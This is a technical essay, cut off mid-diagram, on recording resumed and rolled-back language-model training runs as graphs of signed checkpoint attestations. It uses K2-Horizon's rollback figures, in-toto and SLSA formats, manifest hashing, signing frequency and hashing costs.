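# Recording a resumed or rolled-back training run as a graph of attested checkpoints

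## Restarts, rollbacks and signed records of work

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, in small steps. At each step, a cluster of processors runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted that text) and changes the weights to lower it. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps and can occupy a cluster for weeks or months. Few runs of that length finish without interruption, because machines fail, jobs hang and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Each time, an engineer or an automatic tool has to restart the job from a saved copy of its state.

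The training run behind a finished model is usually a series of shorter jobs joined end to end, plus some work that the developer threw away. An auditor mostly has to take the developer's word for how these pieces fit together. Software engineers have a partial remedy for the same problem. Each step that turns source code into a program can produce a signed statement that identifies its input and output files by cryptographic fingerprint. If each stretch of training produced such a statement, a verifier (whoever checks the records against a policy and accepts or rejects the claimed history) could join the statements into a provenance graph, a directed graph that connects the saved copies of the model to the stretches of training that read and wrote them.

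The training history of K2-Horizon, a family of six open language models, shows what a graph of attested checkpoints would have to describe. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the models with intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and logs. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights and are named by size, such as 7B, 32B and 375B. The accompanying report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), records how often each model's pre-training returned to an earlier point and how far back it went. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

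### How a run stops and resumes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training job's state from which training can continue. An exact continuation requires the full training state, which consists of the weights, optimizer state, step and schedule position, random-number state and place in the data. The K2-Horizon models train with AdamW, a widely used optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate the next change. The step determines the learning rate, which follows a schedule. The random-number state determines any random choices, and the place in the data keeps the job from repeating or skipping text.

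Developers differ in how much of the training state they save. *AcroMELD* (2026) describes a model for recovering fillable forms from PDF files. The model's checkpoints hold the optimizer, scheduler, mixed-precision, random-number and early-stopping state, along with values that tie each checkpoint to a particular data index, configuration and codebase.

The K2 Team writes a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The processors save their shares of the model in parallel, so each checkpoint consists of many files, with the optimizer state in separate ones. To save space, the team replaces older checkpoints with newer ones but keeps a subset, usually one every 5,000 steps.

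A segment is one uninterrupted stretch of training, from loading a checkpoint (or initialising a new model) to stopping. A new segment can begin with a restart or a rollback, which *K2-Horizon* defines by how far back the run goes. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, so the run goes back at most 250 steps. A rollback resumes from an earlier checkpoint and goes back further.

These definitions don't depend on what caused the break. Hardware faults and temporary glitches normally lead to restarts, which the team regards as routine. An in-house tool relaunches the job from the most recent valid checkpoint. A separate monitor checks the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes. If it finds ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2, it relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first bad step. The team calls any such relaunch a "rollback"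 when describing the monitor, but its statistics count it as one only if the run went back by more than 250 steps, which depends on how far the job had got before the monitor detected the high losses. Engineers can also order a deeper rollback by hand.

During pre-training of the 375B model, the loss began to climb from its usual 0.9 at step 84,114 and went as high as 5.4. The job ran until step 84,547, and the run then resumed from step 82,001. The loss did not jump in the version of those steps that led to the final model. The rollback therefore left two versions of about 2,500 steps. One is part of the accepted trajectory, the stretches of training, joined at checkpoints, that led to the final model. The other is an abandoned branch, which is training that the cluster carried out and the developer then discarded by resuming from an earlier point.

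Restarts also discard work. If a job last saved at step 1,000 and fails at step 1,180, the next segment has to redo 180 steps. Strictly, those lost steps are a short abandoned branch, so a count of rollbacks understates the number of abandoned branches in a run, though it does identify the long ones.

### How often and how far

The figures for pre-training are these; the rates follow from the counts.

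| Pre-training run | Steps | Rollbacks | Per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The 375B model has two rows because its pre-training ran in two phases, on different mixtures of data. Each phase has its own step counter, so "step 84,114" is ambiguous without the phase. Of the 40 rollbacks across both phases, 35 followed a spike in the loss. The deepest went back 4,217 steps, which at roughly 33.6 million tokens a step discarded training on about 141 billion tokens, or 2% of the phase. The 7B model's deepest rollback went back 22,124 steps and discarded training on about 441 billion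 tokens, also about 2% of its run.

These numbers seem hard to predict. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same batches at every step, yet one was rolled back 43 times and the other 13. The largest model had the highest rollback rate, but the 7B model's rate was much higher than the 36B's.

Restarts add many more breaks. After pre-training, the 375B model went through mid-training, a shorter stage with longer texts and more carefully chosen data. *K2-Horizon* describes this stage as far calmer than pre-training, but it still had 30 restarts and three rollbacks in 57,000 steps. During one difficult period of pre-training, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times.

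None of this is new or unique to K2-Horizon. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters in 2023, describes developers taking turns on call to restart interrupted jobs by hand after errors, loss spikes or stuck processes. The laboratory's later automatic system responded to loss spikes by returning to an earlier healthy checkpoint and skipping the next batches of data.

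### Digests, signatures and attestations

A signed record of work starts from a file's digest, a short string of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A digest can therefore identify a file. The final weights of the 375B model take up 758 gigabytes, but their SHA-256 digest takes up only 32 bytes.

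A checkpoint consists of many files, so a checkpoint manifest lists the digest of each one. Hashing this list gives a single digest for the whole checkpoint, which changes if any file changes.

A digital signature links the fingerprint to a signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the private key's holder signed these exact bytes and that nobody has altered them since. The signature is not evidence that the content is true, because a developer can sign a false account of a training run as easily as a true one. It assures a verifier only that the developer has vouched for the account and cannot change it later without detection.

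A bare signature on a file also doesn't show whether the signer made the file, tested it, or approved it for release. According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, the signature conveys a single bit, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on what that bit means. An attestation spells out the meaning in a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact, typically about how somebody made it. An artifact here is any fixed piece of data, including a file, a version of some source code or a directory. A checkpoint qualifies if the producer and verifier agree on a way to reduce the directory to one digest, such as a manifest.

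The most common format for attestations comes from in-toto, an open framework whose name is Latin for "as a whole". An in-toto attestation has an outer envelope, which carries the signature, and inside it a statement. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement three main parts:

- The subject lists the artifacts that the statement is about, each with its digest.
- The predicate type is an identifier for the kind of claim, such as a test result or a code review, and so for the fields that a reader should expect.
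- The predicate holds the claim itself.

Subjects match purely by digest, regardless of file type, and file names are optional. This is convenient for checkpoints because engineers often rename and copy them and eventually delete the originals. Two attestations with the same digest concern the same checkpoint, whatever its name or location. However, an attestation may list digests from several hash functions, and agreement on any one of them counts as a match, so a broken function could allow a false match even if the others are secure. The specification leaves it to the producer and consumer to agree on which functions they accept.

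### Links and layouts

The framework comes from a conference paper. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) observed that developers protected the individual steps of making software but not the gaps between them. For example, every package in Linux Mint's disk image carried a signature, but attackers who broke into a web server still got users to download a modified image, and built a network of a hundred hijacked machines within hours.

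Their remedy was to have every step leave a signed attestation, which they called a link. An in-toto link records the step's name, the command that ran, the materials (the artifacts the step took in) and the products (the artifacts it put out), with a digest for each artifact. It can also hold details of the environment and byproducts such as the command's printed output and exit code. The *Metadata Model* in the current in-toto software's documentation has the same fields. The person or automated system that performs the step signs the link. In the newer statement format, the link remains as one of several predicate types, and the products are listed as the statement's subject.

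The 2019 paper explains the mechanism with a small program named foo. In the "tag" step, a developer marks a version of the source file foo.c as ready for release. In the "build" step, Bob compiles that file into the program. The link for "tag" lists foo.c as a product. The link for "build" lists foo.c as its material, with a digest that begins bff95e, and the program foo as its product, with a digest that begins 25c696. If the digest of foo.c is the same in both links, Bob compiled the file that came out of the "tag" step. If someone replaced foo.c between the steps, the digests differ and the chain breaks at that point. The same comparison joins two segments of training, with a checkpoint in place of foo.c.

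Links record what the participants report having done. What they ought to have done is the business of the layout, a policy that the project's owner signs. It has an expiry date and a list of steps in order, and for each step it gives:

- the keys that may sign the link
- the number of separate signers required
- the expected command
- rules for the artifacts

The rule for "build" requires foo.c to match the foo.c among the products of "tag". A layout can also require inspections, which are extra commands that the verifier runs, for example to confirm that an archive contains no stray files.

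The verifier first checks the layout's signature and expiry date. For each step in the layout, it then gathers the links, drops any with an invalid signature, and rejects the product if too few remain. Next, it applies the artifact rules, which tie the links into a graph, and finally it runs the inspections. Torres-Arias and colleagues argue that, as long as no attacker holds the signing keys, a product that passes has gone through all the steps in the right order, authorized parties carried out each step, and nobody altered anything between steps.

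### SLSA build provenance

SLSA defines a more detailed predicate, build provenance, which is stored inside an in-toto statement. Its build definition covers the inputs: the type of build, the parameters that the user set, and the "resolved dependencies", which are the artifacts that the build fetched, with their digests. Its run details cover one execution: the platform that ran it, an identifier, the start and finish times, and byproducts such as logs. The resolved dependencies roughly correspond to a link's materials, and the statement's subject to the link's products, so one chain can include both formats. In a guest post for SLSA, maintainers of in-toto give an example in which a link for fetching the source code connects to a provenance record for the build because both contain the digest of the same commit (a saved version of the code).

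The larger difference is that whoever performs a step signs its in-toto link, while in SLSA, from the second of its three build levels upward, the platform that runs the build produces and signs the provenance. The user who ordered the build has little control over what the provenance contains. At the third level, that user cannot access the signing key, and builds cannot influence one another.

This works well for a small software project that uses someone else's build service. It is less useful for an AI developer that trains on its own cluster, because the user and the platform are the same organisation. The SLSA specification documents this limit. Its third level does not protect against a malicious insider at the platform, and the specification does not cover producers who intend to deceive.

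Two recent systems apply these formats to training, but their designs fit a job that starts and ends only once. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes in-toto predicates that bind a model's digest to claims about its data, code, software environment, hyperparameters and hardware, along with the run's start and end times. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits a model, a dataset and training parameters to a platform, which trains the model and issues a signed in-toto link. Anyone can later check the files against that link.

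### Where training departs from a build

All these formats are modeled on a software build, a short list of steps that are known beforehand and each happen once. SLSA defines a build as a process that runs "within a single build environment" and treats each execution as independent. An in-toto layout pairs each listed step with its link metadata, with the stated aim of preventing anyone from adding, removing or reordering steps.

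A developer cannot write such a list for a large training run, because nobody knows on the first day how many segments the run will have. If each of the four stages in the 375B model's mid-training began as a new job, the 30 restarts and three rollbacks bring the total to 37 segments. Defining a single step, "train", and attaching 37 links to it would not solve the problem. in-toto allows several links for one step to provide redundancy, so it expects several parties to do the same work and report the same result, whereas training segments start from different checkpoints and are supposed to end in different ones.

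Discarded work also fits this scheme poorly. Torres-Arias and colleagues require each step to use the exact file that the previous step produced, and their example of a violation is a step that uses an earlier version of the file from a prior run. A rollback does almost the same thing, deliberately and for good reason. A verifier who sees a segment start from an old checkpoint cannot tell from matching digests alone whether it is an honest rollback or a substitution. The verification procedure also checks only the steps in the layout, so a developer could omit every link from an abandoned branch and still pass.

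A single training segment makes a reasonable SLSA build, even though each segment continues from the last and SLSA's third level forbids one build from influencing the environment of the next. That rule is aimed at hidden influence, and a segment can openly request its checkpoint and list it as a dependency. SLSA also models the whole supply chain as a directed graph of sources, builds and packages. However, the specification has no way to identify which builds together make up one run.

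The alternative is to treat the entire run as one build. The record would be short, but it would list only the initial inputs and the final weights, so a run with 43 rollbacks would look the same as an uninterrupted one. The format has a field for byproducts, but SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file there, and checkpoints would be intermediate files if the whole run were one build.

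Training differs from building software in two other ways. An engineer who loses the log of a software build can often run the build again and get a new one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) holds that training is not deterministic, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. A gap in the graph would therefore be permanent. Developers also change their minds in the middle of a run. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers often treat a model's configuration and training procedure as an open search problem, and concludes that a provenance system cannot require a procedure fixed in advance. The K2 Team calls deliberate changes to the configuration, data or code of a run in progress "interventions".

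There appears to be no published standard for recording a resumed or rolled-back training run. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has one track for source code and one for builds. in-toto's maintainers vet a set of predicate types for common uses and invite proposals for new ones. For now, a developer who wants a signed record of such a run has to build it from these general parts, starting with the record of a single segment.

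## Recording one segment of training

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed claims about models by what they assert. An integrity claim states that a model has a particular digest, and a provenance claim states that a particular process made the model from particular inputs. The record of a training segment needs both kinds of claim. It must include a digest for every checkpoint the segment read or wrote and a signed account of how the segment got from one checkpoint to the next. Existing tools handle most of the integrity part, but the developer has to design some of the provenance part.

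### One digest for a whole checkpoint

Standard signing tools expect a single file, but a model is usually a directory of files, often totaling several hundred gigabytes. Transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024), the summary of a conference talk, gives this as the main reason those tools suit models badly. CoSAI recommends signing one manifest that covers the whole collection. If a developer signed each file separately, files from different versions could be mixed together and every signature would still be valid.

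In a large run, many processes each write their own share of the checkpoint, or shard. They can build the manifest as they go:

1. Each process hashes its shard as it writes it, and sends the file's name and digest to a coordinating process.
2. The coordinating process sorts the entries by name and writes them out in a fixed format. This list is the checkpoint manifest.
3. It hashes the manifest, and the result is the checkpoint's digest.

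If the files have names n₁ to nₖ and contents f₁ to fₖ, and H is the hash function, the checkpoint's digest is

D = H(n₁, H(f₁), n₂, H(f₂), …, nₖ, H(fₖ)).

The last two steps come from CoSAI, which calls D a root hash and suggests using it to refer to the model in other documents, such as SLSA attestations. The first step builds on CoSAI's advice to hash large models file by file and in parallel.

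The manifest needs a fixed format because two programs could otherwise list the same files with different spacing or in a different order and get different digests. File names should be relative to the checkpoint's directory, so that moving the directory doesn't change the digest. A job that loads the checkpoint should reject any file the manifest doesn't list.

Writing the manifest last makes sense because its presence then shows that the checkpoint is complete. A tool that relaunches failed jobs, like the K2 Team's, could skip any checkpoint without a manifest. According to *K2-Horizon*, a scheduled job copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. Anyone could check those copies against the manifest.

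In the first step, a process should be able to expose any damage that occurs while it writes the file, which a later check can do if the digest was computed from the data in memory. If the process instead hashes the file after saving it and reading it back, the digest will match the damaged file and the check will pass. Reading everything back also puts extra load on the storage system.

Splitting a checkpoint into a different number of shards changes its digest but not its weights. Publishing the 375B model changes the stored weights as well, because the training job keeps a master copy at four bytes per weight and the released files use two. No released file will therefore match the digest of a training checkpoint, so the conversion needs its own attestation, with the training checkpoint as its material and the released files as its products.

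### Why the weights are not enough

A manifest that covers only the weights, which are what developers publish, is enough to identify a model but not a point from which training resumed. Two jobs that load the same weights but different AdamW averages will start to diverge at the first step. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) includes a code sketch that covers only the weights. It saves them to a file, reads the file back, hashes it and signs the digest.

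The 375B model's history contains such a case. *K2-Horizon* reports that the second phase of pre-training started from the final weights of the first but discarded the optimizer state. The learning rate then rose from a ten-thousandth of its peak back to the peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The data mixture changed at the same time, so the lost optimizer state may explain only part of the jump. With a weights-only manifest, the digests would be the same whether the second phase had kept or discarded the optimizer state.

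With a weights-only digest, someone with access to the storage system could also tamper with the optimizer state, and so influence the next steps of training, without changing the digest.

The manifest should therefore cover the full training state. It could hold separate digests for the weights, the optimizer state, and the small files that contain the rest, with the hash of these three serving as the checkpoint's digest. A segment's record would then list the checkpoint's digest as its material if the segment loads everything, or the weights' digest if it loads only the weights. No published format appears to prescribe this division, but it would be easy to adopt for K2-Horizon, which already keeps the optimizer state in separate files.

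### What the record should contain

The materials of a segment are the checkpoint it started from (its parent), the training data, the code, the software container and the configuration. For a whole training run, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* also lists the versions of important libraries, the random seeds, the accelerator type and the driver version, and it stores some of these only as hashes. Hashing does little to hide a short value such as a seed, because an outsider can hash every likely seed until one matches.

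The record needs a digest of the training data, the order in which the model saw the data, as a seed or an index file, and the segment's starting and final positions in that order. K2-Horizon's released training data comes to 21.6 terabytes, but the developer has to hash it only once, since every segment can refer to the same data manifest. The order has to be recorded separately because the manifest doesn't determine what the model saw at a given step. *K2-Horizon* reports that four of the models trained on the same corpus in two different orders.

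The step number doesn't reliably give the position in the data. Each batch for the 375B model has 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so step 82,001 starts with sequence 335,872,001 if the run has skipped no data. But some developers skip batches after a loss spike, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's system did so automatically. After a skip, this calculation gives the wrong position.

A stronger option is to fingerprint the data that the job actually consumed. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, present a system that signs and checks models and datasets on graphics processors (GPUs). For datasets it uses a lattice hash, which hashes each example separately and adds up the results, discarding any overflow. The order of addition makes no difference, and for two sets of examples A and B with nothing in common,

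LtHash(A) + LtHash(B) = LtHash(A ∪ B).

Sentry uses this property to check a shuffled dataset against its provider's signature while loading it. A training job could also save the running total in every checkpoint. Subtracting one checkpoint's total from the next would give a fingerprint of the examples used in between, though not of their order. Gan and Ghodsi didn't test this use. In their tests with batches of 32, hashing the data and checking signatures took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare an image dataset, and 5% for a text dataset.

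The record also needs the phase and the segment's first and last steps. The last step is often later than the last checkpoint, and no file preserves the work done between them, so only the record can show that it took place.

The record should state the cause of each start and stop, such as a hardware fault, a loss spike or a planned change, and leave out the words "restart" and "rollback". A verifier can work out from the steps how far a run went back, but the cause is harder to reconstruct. After the spike at step 84,114, the K2 Team's automatic monitor should have picked the checkpoint at step 84,000, the last one before the trouble began. The run resumed about 2,000 steps earlier, so an engineer probably chose the checkpoint by hand, but a record would confirm whether this happened. A stated cause is still only the developer's claim, so the record should include the digest of the training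 log, which lets a verifier who obtains the log check whether the loss jumped.

SLSA advises omitting from the record parameters that don't affect the result, such as a job's priority, after checking that they are harmless. It also recommends moving settings into a configuration file and recording the file's digest. That file can hold the learning rate and batch size.

### Choosing a format

A developer can record this information in an in-toto link, a SLSA provenance record or a new predicate. All three use the same in-toto statement format, with the checkpoints as the subject, but they differ in where they put the remaining information.

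| Information | in-toto link | SLSA build provenance | Custom predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, data, code, container, configuration | `materials` | `resolvedDependencies` | A named field for each |
| Which parts of the parent to load | `environment` (free-form) | `externalParameters` | Its own field |
| First step and starting data position | `environment` (free-form) | `externalParameters` | Their own fields |
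| Last step, final data position, reason for stopping | `byproducts` (free-form) | Extension fields | Their own fields |
| Job identifier | `environment` (free-form) | `invocationId` | Its own field |
| Start and finish times | `environment` or `byproducts` (free-form) | `startedOn`, `finishedOn` | Their own fields |
| Training log | `byproducts` | `byproducts` | Its own field |
| Training platform | Implied by the signing key | `builder.id` | Its own field |

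The link is the simplest. The version that in-toto (2025) published has no dedicated field for the last step or the job identifier. Both can go in a free-form field, but two developers could easily put them in different places under different names, and a general-purpose verifier couldn't reliably find them.

SLSA provenance has fields for the job identifier and the times. It describes what went into a build and which files came out, but a segment also has an end state that nobody chose in advance. There is no obvious place to record the final step except an extension field. SLSA requires readers to ignore fields they don't recognise, and advises that ignoring an extension should never turn a rejection into an acceptance.

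This restricts what an extension field can hold. Suppose a policy forbids segments from discarding the optimizer state, and an extension field records that a segment loaded only the weights. A verifier that doesn't recognise the field will ignore it and accept the segment. The choice to load only the weights belongs in `externalParameters`, where SLSA tells verifiers to reject anything unexpected.

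The list of dependencies has no order, and its completeness is only "best effort" even at SLSA's third build level. A record that omits the parent checkpoint can therefore be valid SLSA provenance. Whoever checks a training run has to require the parent checkpoint as a separate condition, and the developer has to label it to distinguish it from the other inputs.

A custom predicate avoids these problems, but existing tools won't be able to interpret it. in-toto suggests looking through its open proposals before designing a new one, and SLSA recommends its own provenance format without requiring it. For a run with many segments, a custom predicate seems the best choice, provided that it keeps the link's `materials` list. A simple script could then convert each record into an ordinary link that in-toto's existing tools can verify.

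A record of the segment that began with the rollback to step 82,000 might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "step-82250", "digest": {"sha256": "5d0c..."}},
    {"name": "step-82500", "digest": {"sha256": "e19b..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:training-segment:v0",
  "predicate": {
    "jobId": "375b-phase1-0107",
    "materials": [
      {"name": "parent", "digest": {"sha256": "9a41..."}},
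      {"name": "data-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "27f8..."}},
      {"name": "code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "c03e..."}},
      {"name": "container", "digest": {"sha256": "b6d2..."}},
      {"name": "config", "digest": {"sha256": "714a..."}}
    ],
    "stateLoaded": "full",
    "phase": 1,
    "firstStep": 82001,
    "lastStep": 82613,
    "firstSequence": 335872001,
    "lastSequence": 338382848,
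    "startReason": "loss spike, checkpoint chosen by engineer",
    "stopReason": "hardware fault",
    "trainingLog": {"sha256": "40ce..."}
  }
}
```

The starting step and the loss spike are real, but the digests, the job identifier, the engineer's role and the way the segment ends are invented. For brevity, the example leaves out the times and a fixed line that identifies the statement format. The signer's details are in the envelope around the statement. For the first segment of the second phase, `stateLoaded` would be "weights", and the parent's digest would cover only the weights.

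The record lists each checkpoint as a single digest. If it listed every shard, a segment that wrote 40 checkpoints of 1,000 shards each would need 40,000 entries.

### Who signs, and when

Many segments end in a crash, and a crashed job can't sign anything, so the record has to come from a separate program that outlives the job. *K2-Horizon* describes a tool that submits the K2 Team's jobs, relaunches them and can terminate them cleanly. Such a tool would be suitable because it can record which checkpoint it loaded and usually why.

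in-toto's own software can split the work in the same way. Dendron's *in-toto-record*, a short guide to the command of that name, shows how a user first runs it with "start", which creates a preliminary link with the materials, and later with "stop", which completes the link with the products. A launcher could call the first when a segment begins and the second when it notices that the job has ended. It should give the command the small manifest files as materials and products. If it gave the checkpoint directories, the command would have to hash terabytes of shards itself.

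When a segment starts, the job should hash the parent checkpoint as it loads it and compare the result with the digest in the stored manifest. If the launcher just copied that digest instead, the record would name the right parent even if someone had since altered the files. Spoczynski and Melara point out that if the CPU checks the data and then passes it to the GPU, an attacker with access to memory could change it on the way. Hashing the data once it is in GPU memory reduces this risk.

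The launcher should hold the signing key, out of reach of the training code. *AIBoMGen* takes this idea furthest by barring users of its platform from running their own code, which might falsify the record or skip it. They can run only approved training procedures, currently classification and regression with the TensorFlow library. A team like K2's, which wrote its own training framework and sometimes changes code during a run, couldn't work under that restriction. It could still keep the key away from the training job, although the same organisation would control both.

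Long-lived keys can leak. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a post from an open project for signing software, recommends short-lived certificates instead. The training workflow proves its identity to a certificate authority and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log then stores the signature and certificate, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. A segment can run much longer than the certificate lasts, so the launcher should request a new one each time it needs to sign something.

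### How often to sign

The developer can sign once per segment, once per checkpoint, or only for the checkpoints it plans to keep. Pre-training the 375B model took 450,000 steps, with a checkpoint about every 250. That makes about 1,800 checkpoints on the accepted trajectory, plus those on abandoned branches. Keeping one every 5,000 steps leaves 90 on the accepted trajectory.

Runs rarely resume from the checkpoints that are retained. *K2-Horizon* mentions five points from which the 375B model's first phase resumed: steps 82,000, 196,000, 199,500, 200,000 and 200,500. Only step 200,000 is a multiple of 5,000. Signing only the retained checkpoints would avoid recording digests of deleted files, which nobody can check, but four of the five segments would then start from a parent that no earlier record mentions.

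The developer can't reliably predict which checkpoints will matter, either. Mid-training of the 375B model started from the average of four checkpoints, taken every 1,500 steps from step 235,500 to step 240,000. Three of those four also fall outside the 5,000-step pattern.

One signature at the end of each segment would cover every checkpoint, since the record lists them all. But in a segment that runs for thousands of steps, the first checkpoints might sit in storage unsigned for a long time. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between its creation and its signature.

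Signing itself takes little time or storage. Gan and Ghodsi measured 8.94 milliseconds to sign a model with a single digest, and the signed statement took up 558 bytes. At that rate, 1,800 signatures would take 16 seconds and fill about a megabyte. It is therefore best to sign each manifest as soon as its checkpoint is complete, and the full segment record when the segment ends. The signed manifests then survive even if the launcher fails too and the segment record never appears. But 1,800 entries in a public log would reveal the pace of training, so a developer might prefer a private log until the model's release.

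### The cost of hashing

Hashing takes the most computation because it has to process every byte. The 375B model has 379 billion weights. The training job stores each weight in four bytes. If AdamW's two running averages also take four bytes each, a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, or about 4.5 terabytes in total. Hashing all 1,800 checkpoints means processing about 8.2 petabytes.

Published speeds for a single stream of hashing vary. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash the 8.6 gigabytes of weights in GPT2-XL, an older language model. That is about 0.33 gigabytes per second at the slowest. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 2 gigabytes per second. The table applies these speeds to the 375B model. Its last two rows assume that 800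 processes each hash an equal shard of 5.7 gigabytes.

| Method | One checkpoint | 90 retained | All 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream at 0.33 GB/s | 3.8 hours | 14 days | 286 days |
| One stream at 2 GB/s | 38 minutes | 2.4 days | 47 days |
| 800 streams at 0.33 GB/s each | 17 seconds | 26 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| 800 streams at 2 GB/s each | 3 seconds | 4 minutes | 1.4 hours |

Hashing a checkpoint in a single stream is impractical at the lower speed and awkward at the higher one. With parallel hashing, even the slow function takes only 17 seconds per checkpoint, and training can continue meanwhile if the CPUs do the hashing in the background. The number of processes is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much, since the slow function would take a little over a minute with only 200 processes.

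GPUs can hash much faster than CPUs. Ordinary hash functions process a file in sequence, which GPUs do poorly, so Sentry uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the data into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. Gan and Ghodsi found that their fastest design was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. For GPT2-XL with SHA-256, an A100 data-centre GPU was 52 times as fast. If the largest speedup and the 26-second CPU time are for the same hash function, the GPU took about a tenth of a second.

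The largest model in these tests, GPT2-XL, had only 1.6 billion weights. The results are still relevant to larger sharded runs, because each GPU would hash only its own share, and a 5.7-gigabyte share is smaller than GPT2-XL. Memory is not a serious obstacle, since the fastest design needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler design that first copied the weights into one block needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

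Spoczynski and Melara make a similar case for GPU hashing. They say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU, but these figures are better read as estimates than as benchmark results. They also propose rehashing only the parts of a model that have changed. This could save a lot of work in fine-tuning, where developers often freeze most of the layers, but very little in pre-training, where nearly every weight changes between checkpoints.

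GPU hashing has practical complications. A Merkle tree gives a different digest from plain SHA-256 on the same data, so the record has to identify the method and block size. Sentry hashes the weights as they are laid out in memory, so a verifier has to load the checkpoint in the same layout to get the same digest. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of GPU, and a CPU can reproduce them. But Sentry covers only a model's weights, and a developer would have to extend it to the rest of the training state. Plain SHA-256 for each shard is easier, since parallel hashing on CPUs already takes seconds. GPU hashing becomes more useful if CPUs are busy or checkpoints are much more frequent.

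### How far existing tools go

OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification and software library from the Open Source Security Foundation, can already create the signed manifest automatically. It puts the digest of every file into an in-toto statement, signs the statement, and bundles it with the certificate or key information a verifier needs. It works with Sigstore's short-lived certificates and with conventional keys. CoSAI recommends this format and reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

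The library is aimed at finished models. Google (2025) explains the need for it by describing a supply chain in which one team trains a foundation model and another fine-tunes it. All of the original training counts as one stage. A developer could run the library on a checkpoint directory, but the result would be an integrity claim that does not cover the parent checkpoint or the training steps between the two. In September 2025, CoSAI listed signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

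CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity for model signing. The first protects individual models, the second chains signatures to show how models depend on one another, and the third adds structured claims that software can check against a policy. Signed checkpoint manifests on their own reach the first level, and segment records that name their parents are a step towards the second.

*AIBoMGen* comes closer to a segment record because its link for each job can list an existing model among the inputs, so a job could in principle start from a checkpoint. Generating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average for jobs that lasted from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes, all run on one computer with a consumer GPU, an RTX 3060. The time barely changed with the length of the job, but it would grow with the size of the files, so these measurements don't show how long a 4.5-terabyte checkpoint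 would take.

If a developer submitted a run to the platform as 40 jobs, the platform would produce 40 valid links but no statement that they belong together. *AIBoMGen* lists automatically linking records into a full lineage as future work.

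## Joining segments into a graph

If a digest among one segment's outputs matches the parent digest in another segment's record, the second segment continued from the first. A verifier can therefore join the segments of a whole run into a graph by comparing digests, without any extra statement linking the records.

### Checkpoints, segments and edges

The provenance graph has two kinds of node, checkpoints and segments. An edge runs from a checkpoint to every segment that read it, and from a segment to every checkpoint it wrote. If C is the set of checkpoints and S the set of segments, the edges are

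E = {(c, s) : s read c} ∪ {(s, c) : s wrote c}.

All edges should point forward in time, and none connects two checkpoints or two segments directly.

No published specification appears to define such a graph for a training run, but the parts come from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's general model of provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes any history in terms of entities and activities. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, and an activity uses existing entities and generates new ones. In this graph, a checkpoint is an entity, a segment is an activity, and the two kinds of edge are PROV's "usage" and "generation".

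The training data, code and configuration are also entities, but it is simpler to leave them inside the segment records. Most segments share them, so giving them their own nodes would connect almost everything in the graph to everything else.

Each record covers all the edges that touch its own segment, so a verifier can easily walk backwards from a checkpoint. The verifier finds the record that lists the checkpoint as an output, looks up that segment's parent, and repeats this until it reaches the initialisation. Walking forwards is less reliable because the only evidence that a segment read a checkpoint is that segment's own record. If no record shows a segment reading a checkpoint, the verifier can't tell whether nobody resumed from it or somebody withheld the record.

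The sketches below show four basic shapes. Letters are segments and numbers are checkpoints, labelled by step. A prime marks a second checkpoint at the same step.

```
Uninterrupted run
  A → 250, 500, 750, 1000

Restart
  A → 250, 500
  500 → B → 750, 1000

Rollback
  A → 250, 500
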